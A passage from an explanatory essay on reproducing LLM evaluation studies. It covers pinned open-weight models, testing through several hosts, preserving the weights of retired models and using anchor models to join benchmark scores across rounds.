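Baltes and colleagues recommend including at least one open-weight model in any study where researchers choose the models, so that others can rerun part of it. The open-weight model gives later researchers a fixed point of comparison, although it doesn't help them check the closed models' scores. If the main finding also holds for the open-weight model, it depends less on any one company's product. Blankvoort adds that testing only GPT-5.2 in a study of agreeableness, for example, ignores the different ways companies build models.

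OrgForge-IT already meets this recommendation, but Flynt called its open-weight models through Bedrock, which has since closed three of them to new customers. An open-weight model is fixed only if researchers control the copy they use. Most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were on services hosting open-weight models, which contradicts Michaelov and colleagues' claim that such services solve the versioning problem.

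A checksum, or digest, is a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file almost certainly produces a different code, so other people can use the checksum to confirm that they have the same copy. Baltes and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.3 in the program Ollama, where a tag names the 70-billion-parameter version with 8-bit weights, a checksum identifies the file, and one command runs the model.

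With pinned weights, a rerun no longer depends on a host. Researchers still have to record the serving software and hardware, which also affect the output, and the harness has to be available. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 AI agents with personalities and memories into a simulated social network. They ran an open-weight Qwen3.5 model on their own servers and repeated the simulation ten times from the same starting point. Of 37 measures, 32 were stable across the runs. Outsiders can download the model, but they can't rerun the experiment because the software that runs the simulated world is proprietary.

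Their results also show why one open-weight model is a poor substitute for another. With Qwen3.5, the same pairs of agents formed lasting contacts across several runs, and did so more often than chance and the agents' general sociability would explain. Alisch and colleagues did not find this in any other configuration they tried, including those with Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5-Air and the closed Gemini 3.8 Flash, though they ran some of these too few times to detect it.

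Hardware is the main cost. Alisch and colleagues used 32 data-centre GPUs for a model of 122 billion parameters. Small models need far less. Michaelov and colleagues point to two public projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, that give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open-weight models.

### Testing through several hosts

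Running the evaluation on a second host can reveal a serving fault that researchers using a single platform would mistake for a weakness of the model. It also builds a small replication into the original study, because the finding has to hold on both endpoints.

Testing a closed model on a second host can also extend the life of a study. If a team had tested Sonnet 4.5 on both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, which no longer offers it, other existing Bedrock customers could still rerun the Bedrock half of the work. Researchers can also test OpenAI's closed models on both Bedrock and OpenAI's own API, now that Bedrock offers them. A second host no longer helps once the developer retires a model everywhere.

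Calling every model on two hosts roughly doubles the API fees, and each host needs its own account and sometimes its own data agreement. Repeating only a random sample of the questions on the second host would be cheaper. It would reveal a large fault, such as an ignored reasoning setting, but would probably miss a score drop of two or three points.

### Keeping weights and letting outsiders run them

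Researchers can't archive a closed model themselves. *AI model history is being lost*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that research and public accountability suffer when companies retire hosted models, because nobody can consult them afterward. Its author had found only one notable earlier discussion, a 2024 article by Johnson and Obradovich on new methods for retiring AI systems.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the loss of research on past models, safety, and the possible welfare of the models. The promise prevents the permanent loss of the weights, but it doesn't let outsiders send requests to the models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes it as a first step and says that much remains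 to be done, especially in finding practical ways to preserve access.

Storing a model is much cheaper than serving it. The weights of a model the size of Devstral fit on an ordinary hard drive, but serving it requires keeping several GPUs ready. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of public access rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Researchers rarely need an answer immediately, so a developer could limit the cost by loading a retired model for a few announced days a year. Anthropic has not offered this, though it says it is exploring ways to keep some models available.

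Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its chat service for paying users and on its API for people who apply. Anthropic says it will grant API access liberally but does not commit to keeping other models available in this way.

With API access, a researcher whom Anthropic approves can come close to rerunning the original study. The weights should be the same, but the serving software may have changed, and outsiders can't check either. The chat service is less suitable because it may add instructions that the original study did not use. A company that decides who may recheck results about its own product also has a conflict of interest, even if it rarely refuses.

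Releasing the weights of a retired model would remove that conflict. In *Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asks the company to do this for text-davinci-003, which was used in one of the software-engineering studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat. The user argues that the model no longer has any commercial value and that OpenAI has already released gpt-oss. Anyone with the hardware could then test the old findings on the original weights, although the old serving setup would still be missing. But a company can't undo a release, so releasing a recent and capable model would be a much bigger step.

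### Joining old and new scores with anchor models

A benchmark that adds models over the years has to compare scores from different dates in one table. If some of the older models still run, its maintainers can retest them alongside the new one. A model tested in both rounds is called an anchor.

Suppose an anchor scored 80 in the old round and scores 77 now, and a newly added model scores 84 now. If whatever lowered the anchor's score would have lowered every model's by the same amount, the new model's score on the old scale is

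84 + (80 − 77) = 87.

If only the anchor's endpoint drifted, the comparable score is 84. The choice of assumption can change a ranking. Under the first assumption, the new model beats a retired model that scored 85 in the old round, but under the second it loses.

One anchor can't show which assumption is right, but several can help. The table gives three possible results for three anchors.

| Changes in the anchors' scores | Likely explanation | New model's score on the old scale |
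|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, −2 | a common cause, such as a new grader | about 87 |
| −3, 0, +1 | drift in the first anchor's endpoint | about 84 |
| −3, +3, −7 | no common shift | no single correction works |

Noise limits how well anchors can separate these cases. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, the first anchor goes from right to wrong on 6% of the questions and from wrong to right on 3%. Its score falls by 3 points, with a standard error of √((0.09 − 0.03²)/1,000), or about 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the other anchors are equally noisy, two anchors' changes have to differ by about 2.6 points before we can say with 95% confidence that they moved differently. On a 100-question test, they would have to differ by more than eight points.

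The choice of anchors matters as much as their number. If all of them run on Bedrock, a fault in Bedrock's software could lower all their scores at once and look like a change in the grader. Anchors from different developers and hosts, with scores spread across the range, are safer. An open-weight model with pinned weights, running on the same software and hardware as before, is especially useful because its endpoint can't drift. If its score falls by more than noise can explain, the cause must be the harness or the grader. To tell which, the maintainers can regrade the anchors' stored answers from the old round. If answers that scored 80 then score 77 now, the grader has changed.

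Even a common cause may not affect all models equally. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, one OpenAI model's toxicity rate on HELM fell while another's stayed the same. Adding a fixed number of points also makes little sense near the top of the scale, where a model that scores 99 now would get 102. An alternative is to adjust the odds of a correct answer. The anchor's odds fell from 4 to 1 (80%) to about 3.35 to 1 (77%). Reversing that change raises the new model's odds from 5.25 to 1 (84%) to about 6.27 to 1 (86.2%), whereas adding three points gives 87%. The data don't support a ranking that depends on the difference between those two results.

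Each new round requires a full run of every anchor, and anchors are eventually retired. Maintainers therefore have to introduce a replacement while the old anchor still works, so that at least one round includes both. For OrgForge-IT, existing Bedrock customers have until 30 March 2027 to run Devstral side by side on Bedrock and a private server. After that date, the private copy could serve as an anchor for as long as someone maintains it.
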